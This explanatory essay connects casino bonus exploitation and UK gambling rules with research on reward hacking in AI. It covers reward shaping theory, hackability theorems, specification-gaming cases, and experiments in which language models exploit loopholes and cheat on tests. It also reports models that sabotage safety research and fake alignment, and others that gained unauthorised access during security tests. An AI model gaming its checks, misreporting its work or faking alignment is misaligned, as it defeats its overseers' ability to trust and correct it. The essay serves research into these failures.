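One anonymous bonus site counted welcome offers of free spins whose winnings customers could withdraw without a wagering requirement. Its *Regulatory Explainer* reports that the number rose from fewer than six at the start of 2026 to 20 by April, and that 15 of the 20 had dropped the requirement after January 19. The site attributes this to the cost of software. Operators had built their systems for requirements of 30 or 40 times, and a badly adjusted system might apply a requirement of more than ten times, which would break the rules. For operators whose free spins were cheap anyway, paying the winnings in cash was easier.

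The timing supports a connection with the cap, and the explanation is plausible, but nobody seems to have checked the count. Business Matters' *From welcome bonuses to daily free spins* (2026) describes a broader shift from large welcome bonuses to small daily rewards. The Commission may have made this shift easier by deleting an older rule against bonuses that depended on gambling at a set frequency.

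Free spins without a wagering requirement are harder to exploit through skilled play than an ordinary bonus, because the casino usually chooses the game and the size of the bet. Twenty spins at 10p each, on a slot with a 4% edge, return £1.92 on average. A bettor can't raise that average by choosing a better game or betting everything at once, and an ordinary customer can't lose their deposit by misunderstanding the terms. A bettor can still make serious money by claiming the offer many times under different names, which leaves the operator with the same problem that TGP and Fesuge had at registration.

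The spins give this protection partly because they pay so little. A £100 bonus with a ten-times requirement is worth £60 to a careful slots player, so a customer who understood the offers would prefer it to the spins. Operators could also give more free spins and cap the winnings. The 2026 rules do not forbid such a cap, but there is no reliable count of how many operators used one.

Taxes also rose in the same year. IBTimes UK's *What Happens to Your Online Casino Balance When a Brand Quits Britain* (2026) reports that casino brands were leaving the country after duty on online gaming rose to 40%. At that rate, a casino keeps £60 of every £100 that customers lose, before its other costs, so it has less to spend on attracting them. Operators might have cut their bonuses even without a cap. The average offer could also change because the brands that left were more or less generous than those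 that stayed.

Better evidence should come from an evaluation by the National Centre for Social Research, commissioned by the Gambling Commission and the government. According to the Commission's *Autumn 2023 consultation*, the researchers will survey gamblers over time and interview customers and operators. The Commission is also exploring how to measure offers from before and after the change. To separate the effect of the cap from that of the tax, it would help to compare casino bonuses that customers previously had to wager more than ten times with bonuses that were already below the limit, since the higher tax affected both kinds of bonus.

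## Reward hacking in AI from 1998 to 2024, and what theory says about loophole-free rewards

AI researchers have dealt with exploited rewards for about as long as casinos have dealt with exploited bonuses. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal.

An agent learning to ride a bicycle will hardly ever reach a distant goal by accident, so it helps to reward progress along the way. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. According to a passage quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On each lap it earned reward while riding towards the goal and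 lost nothing while riding away. Randløv and Alstrøm's own diagnosis suggests penalising the agent for riding away.

The best-known case of this kind comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where players score points by hitting targets along the course, though most people understand that the aim is to finish first. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company trained on the score alone. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, timing its turns to hit them each time. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored 20% more than human players on average.

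OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race. In its post, it reported no fix for the boat. It suggested asking people to rate an agent's runs, inferring from many similar games what players usually want, or having agents imitate people, who mostly finish the course. It warned that all these methods might have faults of their own.

### Payments that cancel on the way back

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a way to add intermediate rewards without creating a loop that an agent can repeat to collect extra reward. Klassen's lecture explains the method with a small bicycle problem, but three places are enough to show the idea.

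Suppose an agent can go from A to B, from B to C, and from C either to the goal or back to A. It earns 100 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for every other step. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for the step from A to B and 3 for the step from B to C. Alternatively, the designer could give each place a score (0 for A, 3 for B, and 6 for both C and the goal) and add the change in score to the agent's points at every step, including when the change is negative.

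| Step | No added reward | One-way bonus | Change in score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A to B | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| B to C | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| C back to A | −1 | −1 | −7 |
| Whole lap | −3 | +3 | −3 |

With the one-way bonus, going straight to the goal earns 104 points, but each lap beforehand adds another 3, so the agent does best by putting off the finish as long as it can. When the designer instead rewards changes in score, the bonuses on a lap are 3, 3 and −6. These add up to zero, so the agent loses 3 points per lap, as it did before the designer added anything.

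Ng and colleagues called the score a potential, written Φ. Their general rule also allows for discounting, which means that a reward counts for less the further in the future it is. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, a number between 0 and 1. For a move from state s to state s′, the added reward is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see why this is safe, add up the payments over a run that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

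[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The same happens to every later potential, and after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is less than 1 and the run goes on indefinitely, the first of those terms shrinks towards zero. The added rewards are then worth −Φ(s₀) in total, whatever the agent does. (If a discounted run can stop, the remaining term depends on when it stops, so the designer should give the final state a potential of zero.)

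Subtracting the same amount from every policy's total reward can't change which policy is best. Klassen notes that because the subtraction applies to every policy, nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal. Without discounting, the theorem also requires that every policy eventually reach a final state where the agent can earn nothing more.

*Reward Shaping*, a set of lecture notes, credits Porteus with an earlier version of the result in 1975. According to the notes, Ng and colleagues also proved that only added rewards of this form preserve the best policies, though this partial converse requires a further assumption about how the environment can move between states.

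It matters that the designer rewards changes in the score. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts this with direct shaping, which gives the agent the score itself as a reward at every step. Under direct shaping, an agent in the example that could wait at C would collect 6 points a step for doing nothing.

The designer still has to choose the potential. Klassen points out that learning would be easy if each state's potential equalled the most reward an agent could get from there, but a designer who knew those values would have little need for training. A rough estimate, such as the negative distance to the goal, can still guide the agent. A bad estimate may slow learning, but it doesn't change which policy is best.

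### Shaping the wrong reward

The theorem compares the shaped reward with the original, which may itself be wrong. If circling in the lagoon is the highest-scoring plan in CoastRunners, it remains so after a designer adds potential-based rewards for progress around the course.

Osei (2026) deliberately built an example of this in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. A simulated cleaning robot moves around a five-by-five grid with four dirty squares and a bin. Its reward comes from a sensor that counts squares that don't look dirty. The robot can carry dirt to the bin, as its designer wants, or hide it under a rug. Osei added potential-based rewards for getting closer to dirt, or closer to the bin when the robot was carrying dirt.

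After 500 practice runs, the robot reached a sensor score of 23 out of 24 without putting any dirt in the bin. A policy that Osei wrote by hand always used the bin and averaged 23.9 on the sensor across 20 layouts. Cleaning up the dirt and hiding it earned nearly the same sensor reward, but hiding it took fewer steps. Shaping helped the robot find the dirt but did not reward putting it in the bin. Osei trained the robot on only one layout and created the flaw on purpose, so the experiment can't show how often real rewards have such flaws.

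Flawed rewards may be very common in research on self-driving. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues applied eight simple checks to rewards that other researchers had used to train self-driving systems, and found problems in nearly all of them.

### Why operators can't pay bonuses this way

Like the bicycle riding in a circle, a matched bettor ends where they started, with cash and no open bets, but is about $26 richer after a $50 offer because the payments along the way do not cancel out. To copy Ng and colleagues' method, an operator would have to take back whatever bonus it had paid when the customer cashed out.

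Casinos came close to this with non-withdrawable bonuses, but they could not take the bonus back from customers who had lost everything. In the earlier example, a customer gets a $100 bonus on a $100 deposit and plays a fair game until the balance reaches $1,000 or zero. The customer loses everything four times in five, but has an expected profit of $80. If the casino could bill the losers for the $100 bonus, it would recover an average of 0.8 × $100 = $80 per customer, and the customer's expected profit would be zero.

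An AI designer can subtract as many points as the method requires, and the agent can't refuse to take part in training. A casino can hardly bill a customer for losing its bonus. Even if it could, the bonus would only be a loan, and few people would open an account to get one.

Potential-based shaping and betting bonuses also have different purposes. Shaping helps an agent find the best policy, and it is safe because it leaves that policy unchanged. A betting operator pays a bonus to change what people do. For someone who cares only about money, the best plan at ordinary odds is usually not to bet, so a bonus that left that plan unchanged would not get them to bet.

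### When a proxy can never mislead

Potential-based shaping is one way to alter a reward safely. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked more broadly whether, for any true reward and any proxy, a policy change that raises the proxy reward could ever lower the true reward.

Write J₁(π) for the average total that a policy π earns under one reward, and J₂(π) for its average total under the other. The two rewards are hackable, in a given environment and for a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

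J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, some change of policy raises one total and lowers the other. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable. An unhackable proxy may give two policies equal totals when one is better under the true reward, but it never reverses their order.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic, at 1 point, is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning just the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, because none of the eight possible combinations scores higher than another while being worth less to the owner.

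Small differences in value can determine whether a reward is hackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points to the owner, giving the robot 1 point for each room is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same reward is hackable, because the attic and bedroom together earn the robot 2 points and the kitchen only 1, though the owner values the kitchen at 3 and the other two rooms at 2.5 combined.

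An unhackable pair of rewards is uninteresting if one reward is trivial (every policy gets the same total) or if the two are equivalent (they rank all policies in the same order). Potential-based shaping produces equivalent rewards because it shifts every policy's total by the same amount.

Skalse and colleagues proved that no other unhackable pairs exist if the set of policies contains an open set. Roughly, the set must include some policy and every policy whose action probabilities differ only slightly from that policy's. The set of all policies that choose actions at random, with fixed probabilities in each state, meets this condition. The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states, all of them reachable, and a finite number of actions, with at least two to choose from.

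The proxy that ignores the kitchen is safe when the cleaning robot has only eight fixed plans, but it becomes hackable once the robot can adjust how often it cleans each room. If the robot cleans each room half the time, it earns an average of 1 point under the proxy, and its work is worth 1.5 to the owner. If it then raises the attic to 60% and lowers the kitchen to 30%, the proxy total rises to 1.1 while the true total falls to 1.4.

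The general argument is geometric. A policy's total reward is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there, with later visits discounted. Each reward function therefore defines a direction in which changing those frequencies raises the total. If two reward functions have different directions, some small change raises the total under one and lowers it under the other. If the set of policies is open, a small enough change of this kind stays within the set.

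The theorem still applies if a designer considers only good policies, on the grounds that competent training should discard the rest. This is because the policies whose total reward is within a fixed distance of the best contain an open set, however small the distance. The theorem also applies to policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given state.

### Restricting what the agent can do

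However, Skalse and colleagues proved that when the agent has only a finite list of policies, a true reward always has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. They gradually tilt the direction of the true reward until two policies that it ranked differently become equal, without reversing the order of any pair. This doesn't work with an open set of policies, because even the slightest tilt reverses some pair.

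*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small omission in this proof by requiring that the policies not all lie on a single line when plotted by how often they take each action in each state. If they do, changing the reward can only keep their order, make them all equal or reverse the whole order.

The proof starts from the true reward, which the designer usually can't write down. It therefore shows that a safe proxy exists, but not how to find one.

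A guarantee that covers fewer policies is easier to prove but less informative. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired reward and the true reward are unhackable on a set containing only the best policy under the repaired reward and a reference policy. This helps someone decide whether to replace one policy with the other, but the guarantee doesn't cover any other policy.

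Designers can also remove the choices on which the proxy and true rewards differ. If the owner locks the kitchen, a proxy that rewards work in the attic and bedroom matches the owner's values exactly, even for a robot that acts at random. Similarly, a betting bonus of free spins on one slot machine at a fixed stake leaves the customer almost nothing to decide.

### How much the theorem implies in practice

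The theorem proves that a harmful change of policy exists, but training may never find it. Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict, partly because it counts policies with a low total proxy reward but a very high total true reward. A robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find a policy that solves climate change, so it does no harm if the dishwashing reward ranks that policy low.

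*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the requirement "clearly too restrictive" and argues that a definition should distinguish reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the goal, and set a level of true reward below which a result counts as hacking. That would be closer to what most designers worry about, since a proxy that occasionally misranks two good policies may be usable. But the strict theorem does rule out writing an imperfect reward so carefully that any agent can optimise it safely. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers have to limit the available policies, limit the optimisation or use methods that don't depend on maximising a reward. They also recommend testing a policy trained on a learned reward before deploying it.

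Stopping early can help because hacking sometimes appears late. Skalse and colleagues report that in 2022 Pan and colleagues wrote imperfect rewards by hand for several environments and found hacking in five of nine settings. In some experiments of this kind, the proxy and true totals rose together at first, then the true total suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising, so a designer who watched only the proxy would have missed the collapse.

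### Faults in the reward and faults in the environment

The theorem on hackable rewards assumes that the agent trains in the environment where it will later work, and that only the reward may be wrong. Dharna and colleagues distinguish flawed rewards from flawed environments and consider both. They collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour, 16 of them newly told by the researchers involved. The cases were chosen because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how often such behaviour occurs, but it does record how researchers responded.

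| Training task | What earned reward | What the agents did | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot hand, 2017 | A person watching a screen thought it had grasped an object | Put the hand between the camera and the object | Visual cues that made depth easier to judge |
| Hide-and-seek, 2020 | Staying hidden | Carried a wall away across an endless plain | Walls around the area and a penalty for leaving it |
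| StarCraft II, 2019 | Winning small battles | Left the area where they had control, so that the game's built-in AI fought for them | A change to the boundary that stopped the built-in AI from taking over |
| Pokémon Red, 2024 | Reaching screens unlike any seen before | Stayed in the first town near animated water and flowers | A stricter test of what counted as new |

How a case of reward hacking is classified depends partly on which repair the designer picks. The Pokémon repair changed only the reward, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map. In StarCraft, the researchers changed only the environment, but they could instead have penalised the agents whenever the built-in AI took over. Dharna and colleagues say that they would then have classified the case as a flawed reward.

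In hide-and-seek, the researchers changed both. The agents then developed some of the strategies the researchers had hoped for, such as blocking doorways with boxes and using ramps to get over walls. Although walls had stopped one strategy, the agents later found more bugs in the simulated physics. Seekers learned to move a box while standing on it, and hiders learned to push ramps out through the corners of the play area.

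Some training environments are themselves learned. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a neural network to imitate the shooting game Doom, then trained an agent entirely inside the imitation. Dharna and colleagues recount that the agent learned to move in a way that kept the imitation's monsters from ever completing a fireball. The real game lacks this flaw, so a policy that relied on it would fail there.

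*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theorem to this case. If a set of policies contains an open set, any two models of an environment rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless the models are equivalent or one gives every policy the same total reward. Limiting the agent to a finite list of policies helps less than it does with rewards, because a useful model that never reverses the true ranking may not exist.

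However, the paper gives a limit on how large the disagreement can be. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1 point, and the model's probabilities for what happens next are never wrong by more than a tenth of a percentage point in total. If γ is 0.9, the largest possible total is 10 points, and a policy that beats another by more than 0.1 points in the model cannot lose to it by more than 0.1 points in reality. If γ is 0.99, the largest total is 100 points and the limit is 10. Planning further ahead raises the limit from 1% of the largest total to 10%, even though the model is equally accurate.

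### When more capable agents find more

An environment can seem free of exploits because no agent has yet been good enough to find one. In one standard test in the dungeon game NetHack, an agent must reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. Earlier methods often failed. Klissarov and colleagues (2024) rewarded the agent along the way using a language model's judgements of progress, and the agent succeeded 40% of the time, which was unprecedented.

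Dharna and colleagues report that when the researchers looked at the runs, they found the agent staying on the first level, where it hunted and ate a monster called a yellow mould. Eating it made the game's character hallucinate, so nearby monsters kept changing their appearance. Eventually one of them looked like the Oracle, and the test counted that as success. Earlier algorithms had not found this exploit. The researchers suspected that the added rewards had made the agent explore more effectively and so reach rarer parts of the game.

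Greater ability does not always lead to more hacking. In 2022, OpenAI researchers trained agents to play Minecraft, first by imitating videos of people and then by rewarding them for obtaining items. A glitch let an agent make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it. The agent received the reward for the item but couldn't use it. An agent that had learned from a broad range of human play exploited the glitch and failed to learn to make even a wooden pickaxe, because it never had a real crafting table.

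A second agent, which had been trained on only the first few minutes of human games, avoided this trap. According to the researchers, this was because it could already make basic tools. Those tools let it mine materials that earned more reward later, and an agent relying on phantom items would have missed that reward.

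## Experiments on repairing AI rewards, 2025 and 2026

In most of the cases so far, researchers noticed an exploit, repaired the reward or the environment by hand and reported the results. Liu, Mou and colleagues automated this cycle in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026). They rewarded a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, for scoring well under written rules, turned each successful exploit into a new rule and trained the model further.

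Their collection, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two come from real regulations on subjects such as airline tickets, drug patents, insider trading and the salary cap in American basketball. People had found loopholes in all of these regulations, and the authorities had later closed them with amendments. The researchers removed the amendments and tested whether training would lead the model to find the loopholes. The other 40 systems are 20 invented institutions with planted loopholes, and versions of the same 20 set in imaginary worlds so that the model could not recognise the institutions.

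### How the contest works

The model reads the rules, the patches so far and a list of what earns and loses points. In the airline system, for example, a traveller earns a point for every dollar saved and 50 points for arriving. The model writes a plan in ordinary prose. A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, identifies which actions from a hidden list the plan involves, uses hidden, fixed rules to predict their results, and adds up the points.

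The first model writes six plans in each round. A plan that breaks a patch, or that makes no sense, earns a reward of 0. Any other plan earns

reward = (1 if it beats the best score so far, otherwise 0.5) + (its rank in the round, scaled from 0 to 1)

A valid plan therefore earns between 0.5 and 2. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average of the six. If the average is 1.2, a record-breaking plan with a reward of 2 becomes more likely, and a plan that broke a patch becomes less likely.

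After each round, Gemini writes a patch for every successful exploit, and the model receives these patches in the next round. The main experiment ran for ten rounds, or 60 plans per rule system. The procedure resembles a casino that bans another method whenever somebody profits but never changes what it pays for.

To measure the results, Liu and colleagues also used Gemini to judge whether each exploit used the same loophole that a real amendment had closed. Recall is the share of amendments that at least one exploit matched, and precision is the share of exploits that matched an amendment. They compared training against three methods that also produced plans but left the model unchanged.

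| Method | Recall, real regulations | Precision, real regulations | Recall, planted loopholes | Recall, imaginary worlds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All the plans at once, with no patches | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Rounds of plans, showing the model each new patch | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Combining and altering the best plans | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
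| Training | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

Training did best on the real regulations, and four other open models trained in the same way rediscovered 46% to 52% of the amendments. But the untrained model had already found 54% by writing 60 plans for a high score. It had probably read about many of these loopholes, so some of the rediscovery may be memory. In the imaginary worlds, where memory should help least, training did worse than writing all the plans at once. Still, in a system about social-media engagement, the trained model's best plan scored about 25 times as much as the best plan from an untrained model that saw its own patches.

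A single broad plan can also account for a lot of recall. One airline plan matched nine of the ten real amendments. Its steps included hidden-city ticketing (buying a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and getting off at the connection) and counting fuel surcharges when comparing fares. Liu and colleagues interpret the second step as exploiting weak auditing of surcharges, although any careful traveller would do the same.

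The judge was reasonably reliable when checked against human labels. Two people independently labelled 100 pairs of exploits and amendments and agreed on 83, and a third person settled the other 17. The judge matched the final label on 93 of the 100 pairs. Its mistakes included counting a plan as an exploit when the plan only did what the amendment required.

### Larger penalties and longer lists of patches

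Liu and colleagues tested whether harsher penalties would stop the exploits. On the social-media platform, the penalty is 10 points for a removed post and 100 for a suspended account. The researchers multiplied all such penalties by factors from 0 to 20, so the penalty for a suspension ranged from 0 to 2,000 points. Higher penalties delayed the first successful exploit but barely changed recall.

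One likely reason is that the penalties were for bad outcomes, which a good exploit avoids. Raising the penalty for account suspension doesn't affect a plan that never gets the account suspended. High wagering requirements had a similar weakness, because long-shot bettors usually went bust before completing them.

The reward rule may also have weakened the penalties. It uses only a plan's rank and whether the plan sets a record, so a plan that loses 2,000 points can get the same reward as one that loses 100. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about penalties in a system that trains directly on scores.

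Changes to the training method didn't help much either. On three of the real regulations, average recall was 70% without any defence. The most effective change, which made the model's plans less varied, reduced it to 57%. When asked to review its own exploits, the model flagged only 37% of them. It often refused a blunt request to hack a rule system, but almost never refused to write a high-scoring plan that did so.

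The researchers then extended training to 100 rounds on five of the real regulations.

| Rule system | Different exploits found | Round with the highest score, counting from 0 | Real amendments rediscovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US government purchasing | 46 | 50 | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 0 | 70% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 36 | 30% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 12 | 70% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 1 | 80% |

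The model found exploits throughout. Many later plans reworded an old method to satisfy the patches, because the patches tended to prohibit visible features of an exploit without blocking its mechanism. A bettor does the same by covering 35 of the 37 numbers when a casino bans betting on red and black together.

The number of exploits is a misleading measure of failure because it gives a trivial exploit the same weight as a lucrative one. An operator that had reduced a $95 exploit to $2 would be fairly satisfied, even if customers kept finding new ways to make the $2. In most of the systems, the best score came early and later scores declined. By the final round, none of the plans passed in four of the five systems, and one in six passed in the other.

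Credit cards are the closest of these systems to a betting bonus, since banks also pay people to sign up and spend. The model found 32 exploits in the credit card system and received 32 patches, but no plan after round 1 beat that round's best score of 328. Liu and colleagues report that later plans kept the underlying exploit while adapting to the patches. The paper doesn't give the card's terms or describe the plans, so it is unclear whether the exploits resembled those bonus hunters use.

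In place of a human rule-maker, Gemini wrote a patch for each exploit and left the scoring alone. A human regulator might consult, wait for more evidence or redesign the whole scheme. The outcomes were also simulated, and Liu and colleagues describe the results as evidence for a mechanism rather than a measurement of economic damage. They argue that exploitation continues unless a patch repairs the reward itself, but they didn't test such a repair. Their experiment mainly shows that adding prohibitions achieves little when the rewards stay the same.

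### Correcting a reward where it pays too much

In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, a designer writes a proxy reward and trains an agent on it. A person then compares the agent's runs with those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers, and picks the better run in each pair. The method uses these choices to learn a correction, g, which it adds to the proxy reward. The agent then trains again on the repaired reward, and the cycle repeats.

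The comparisons have to be turned into numbers. The method assumes that the chance of someone preferring run 1 to run 2 depends on the difference in their total rewards:

chance = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of run 1 − reward of run 2))

A run worth 2 points more should win about 88% of comparisons. Many different corrections could fit the same answers, however. If the proxy reward favours the wrong run, the method can either lower that run's reward or raise the other's. It chooses between them by minimising

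prediction error + λ₁ × (average g² on pairs that the proxy ranked correctly) + λ₂ × (average g² on the preferred run, in pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly)

The second term penalizes changes where the original reward already matched the person's preference. The third penalizes raising the reward of the preferred run, so the correction mostly lowers the reward of the run that the proxy scored too high. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink as comparisons accumulate.

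A simplified version of an example in the paper, with invented figures, shows why this matters. An agent chooses one of four destinations.

| Destination | Proxy reward | True value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 5 |
| D | 8 | 8 |

The agent goes to A, and the reference policy goes to C. A person prefers C, so the method lowers A's reward below 4. The highest reward is now at D, which is also the best destination, so one comparison was enough. If the method had instead raised C's reward above 10, the agent would have gone to C and might have stayed there.

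The method can miss a destination that the proxy undervalues. Suppose B is really worth 9. After the first correction, the agent still goes to D, and the person prefers D to C. The repaired reward already ranks D above C, so the method changes nothing further and the agent never tries B.

The researchers tested the method on four simulated tasks with known exploits.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy reward | What the agent learned |
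| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting pandemic restrictions | Ignored the political cost of lockdowns | Kept strict lockdowns when few people were infected |
| Giving insulin to a diabetic patient | Gave priority to the cost of treatment | Saved money at the expense of the patient's health |
| Controlling cars that join a motorway | Measured the average speed of traffic | Blocked the slip road so that nobody could join |
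| Watering tomatoes | Counted tomatoes that looked watered | Went to a sprinkler that made dry tomatoes look watered |

They compared the new method with learning a reward from scratch using only human-style preferences, with another way of learning a correction, and with methods that kept the agent close to the reference policy. Over three runs of each task, the new method matched or beat all of them by the end of training. After two corrections, it was well ahead on every task except traffic, where it tied with learning a reward from scratch.

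The method that started from scratch failed in the tomato task. In the 1,800 comparisons it used, the better runs visited more tomatoes, so it rewarded the agent for entering any square with a tomato, and the agent stayed on one. The true reward counted only the first visit. The designer's original reward already handled tomatoes correctly. Its only serious fault was at the sprinkler, so the new method left the tomato reward unchanged.

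The main weakness of the evidence is that no human compared any runs. The researchers generated the answers from the true reward, with some random errors. Each round required 361 comparisons for tomatoes or traffic and 6,241 for the pandemic. People would find it tedious to compare thousands of lockdown histories, and their mistakes might be less random.

The repaired rewards for the traffic and pandemic tasks continued to work well when agents trained on them for longer, but performance in the insulin task eventually deteriorated.

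### Penalising the exploit directly

In a simpler case, Osei's cleaning robot learned to hide dirt under a rug instead of taking it to the bin. Osei repaired the reward by deducting 2 points each time the robot covered dirt, and another 2 if it was still carrying dirt when the run ended. Covering a dirty square had earned the robot 1 point from the sensor, so after the change it lost 1 point overall for doing so.

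Osei also showed that the cost measured the flaw in the reward exactly. The robot can carry only one piece of dirt at a time, and each piece that disappears from the sensor's view ends up in the bin, under a rug or in the robot's possession. Every piece raises the sensor score by 1, but only a piece in the bin counts as real cleaning. Over a whole run, then,

gain in sensor score = dirt put in the bin + cost

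A designer who could limit the cost to 1 would know that the gain in the sensor score exceeded the real cleaning by at most 1. Osei used the penalty instead of trying such a limit.

After training with the penalty, the robot covered nothing and put two of the four pieces of dirt in the bin. Before, it had covered two and binned none. The sensor score was 23 both times. Osei describes the new policy as free of abandoned dirt too, but it had a cost of 1 without any covering, so the robot must have ended the run holding a piece. (The original robot's figures are also slightly inconsistent. The sensor starts at 20, so the reported gain of 2 would give 22.)

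Besides adding the penalty, Osei gave the robot 20 recorded runs in which a hand-written policy delivered dirt properly, and drew half of each training batch from them. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote these recordings, and performance fell back towards that of the original robot. A penalty can remove the gain from an exploit without teaching an agent the harder behaviour that the designer wants. The repaired robot also trained for 800 runs instead of 500, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

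Liu and colleagues multiplied penalties by 20 to little effect, whereas Osei removed an exploit with a penalty of 2. Osei's penalty applied to the exploit itself, and the robot had no other way to fool the sensor. Penalizing the exploit directly works in a grid of 25 squares where the designer can list every way for dirt to disappear. A casino that lists prohibited bets is trying to do the same thing in a far larger game.

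### Instructions and a way out

Developers can also try to prevent exploitation after training, by changing what they tell a model. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight tests of whether models exploit flaws in a task. In one, a model has to summarise several articles, but one of the files is empty. The model can see that the checking program tests only the format of the answers. It cheats if it invents a summary without mentioning that the file is empty. In another, a customer-service model can avoid bad ratings by sending the feedback link less often to angry customers.

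The researchers first compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning that taught them to reason through problems in writing. The trained model exploited the tests more often in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. The increase averaged 301% in the coding tests and 43% in the others. Some of the increase may reflect greater ability, since before training the models often made too little progress on the harder tests to be able to cheat. OpenAI has separately found that its models reasoned more about how they would be graded over the course of some training of this kind.

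Giving a finished model more time to reason had a weaker effect. All six models that the researchers tested at low and high reasoning settings cheated more at the high setting, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error.

Two changes to the instructions reduced cheating. The first let the model do something else when a task was impossible, such as skip an article whose file was empty. This cut invented summaries to under 3% for every model except Grok 4, which still did so 7% of the time. A similar option worked less well in coding tests where one of the automatic checks required a wrong answer. The second change prohibited the particular exploit. This nearly eliminated false entries in a test about recording sales and reduced overall cheating for every model except one that already rarely cheated.

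Such instructions are easier to write in an experiment than in practice, because the researchers knew which exploit they were looking for and developers usually don't.

The models in that study are now old, but instructions also partly worked on a newer one. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, the model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and on 20% when told not to cheat.

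### When reward hacking spreads

Learning to cheat on one task can also change how a model behaves on others. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on coding tasks that allowed cheating. The models went on to sabotage safety research and pretend to share their developers' aims, although none of the coding tasks had rewarded either behavior.

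Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with the openly available model Llama 3.3 70B and 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. They told the model about two tricks: ending the program before the tests ran, and recognising the test inputs and returning the expected answers. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it cheated almost every time by the end. It also behaved worse in unrelated simulations, including one where a trading assistant could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking securities law.

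MacDiarmid and colleagues had found that a change to the training instructions largely prevented this spread. In this method, called inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable, or even ask for it. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) had found that models trained to imitate examples of bad behaviour picked up less of it when the method was used. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, the added text included "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Models trained with such text still cheated on the coding problems, but in the other simulations they behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat.

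Jose and Stastny note, however, that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues in 2026, found no measurable benefit on the models it used.

A more permanent version of the idea failed. Before the coding training, Jose and Stastny trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking and defended that view when challenged, so a developer who checked the repair by asking for its opinion would have thought it had worked. But after the model learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misconduct across four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened the model's association between cheating and bad behaviour.

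Inoculation has no obvious equivalent in betting. It leaves the exploit open and tries to limit what the model learns from using it, whereas a bookmaker that openly permitted matched betting would keep losing the same money. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tentatively proposes going further in *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*. It suggests that if flawed training is going to produce some unwanted motive, developers should try to make it a harmless kind of reward-seeking that they chose in advance.

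### Repairs inside the laboratories

AI companies now train a model on many environments, each with its own tasks and reward, and must find the flawed ones. The most detailed account of this work is Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published it after its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The account is the company's own, but it describes several failures.

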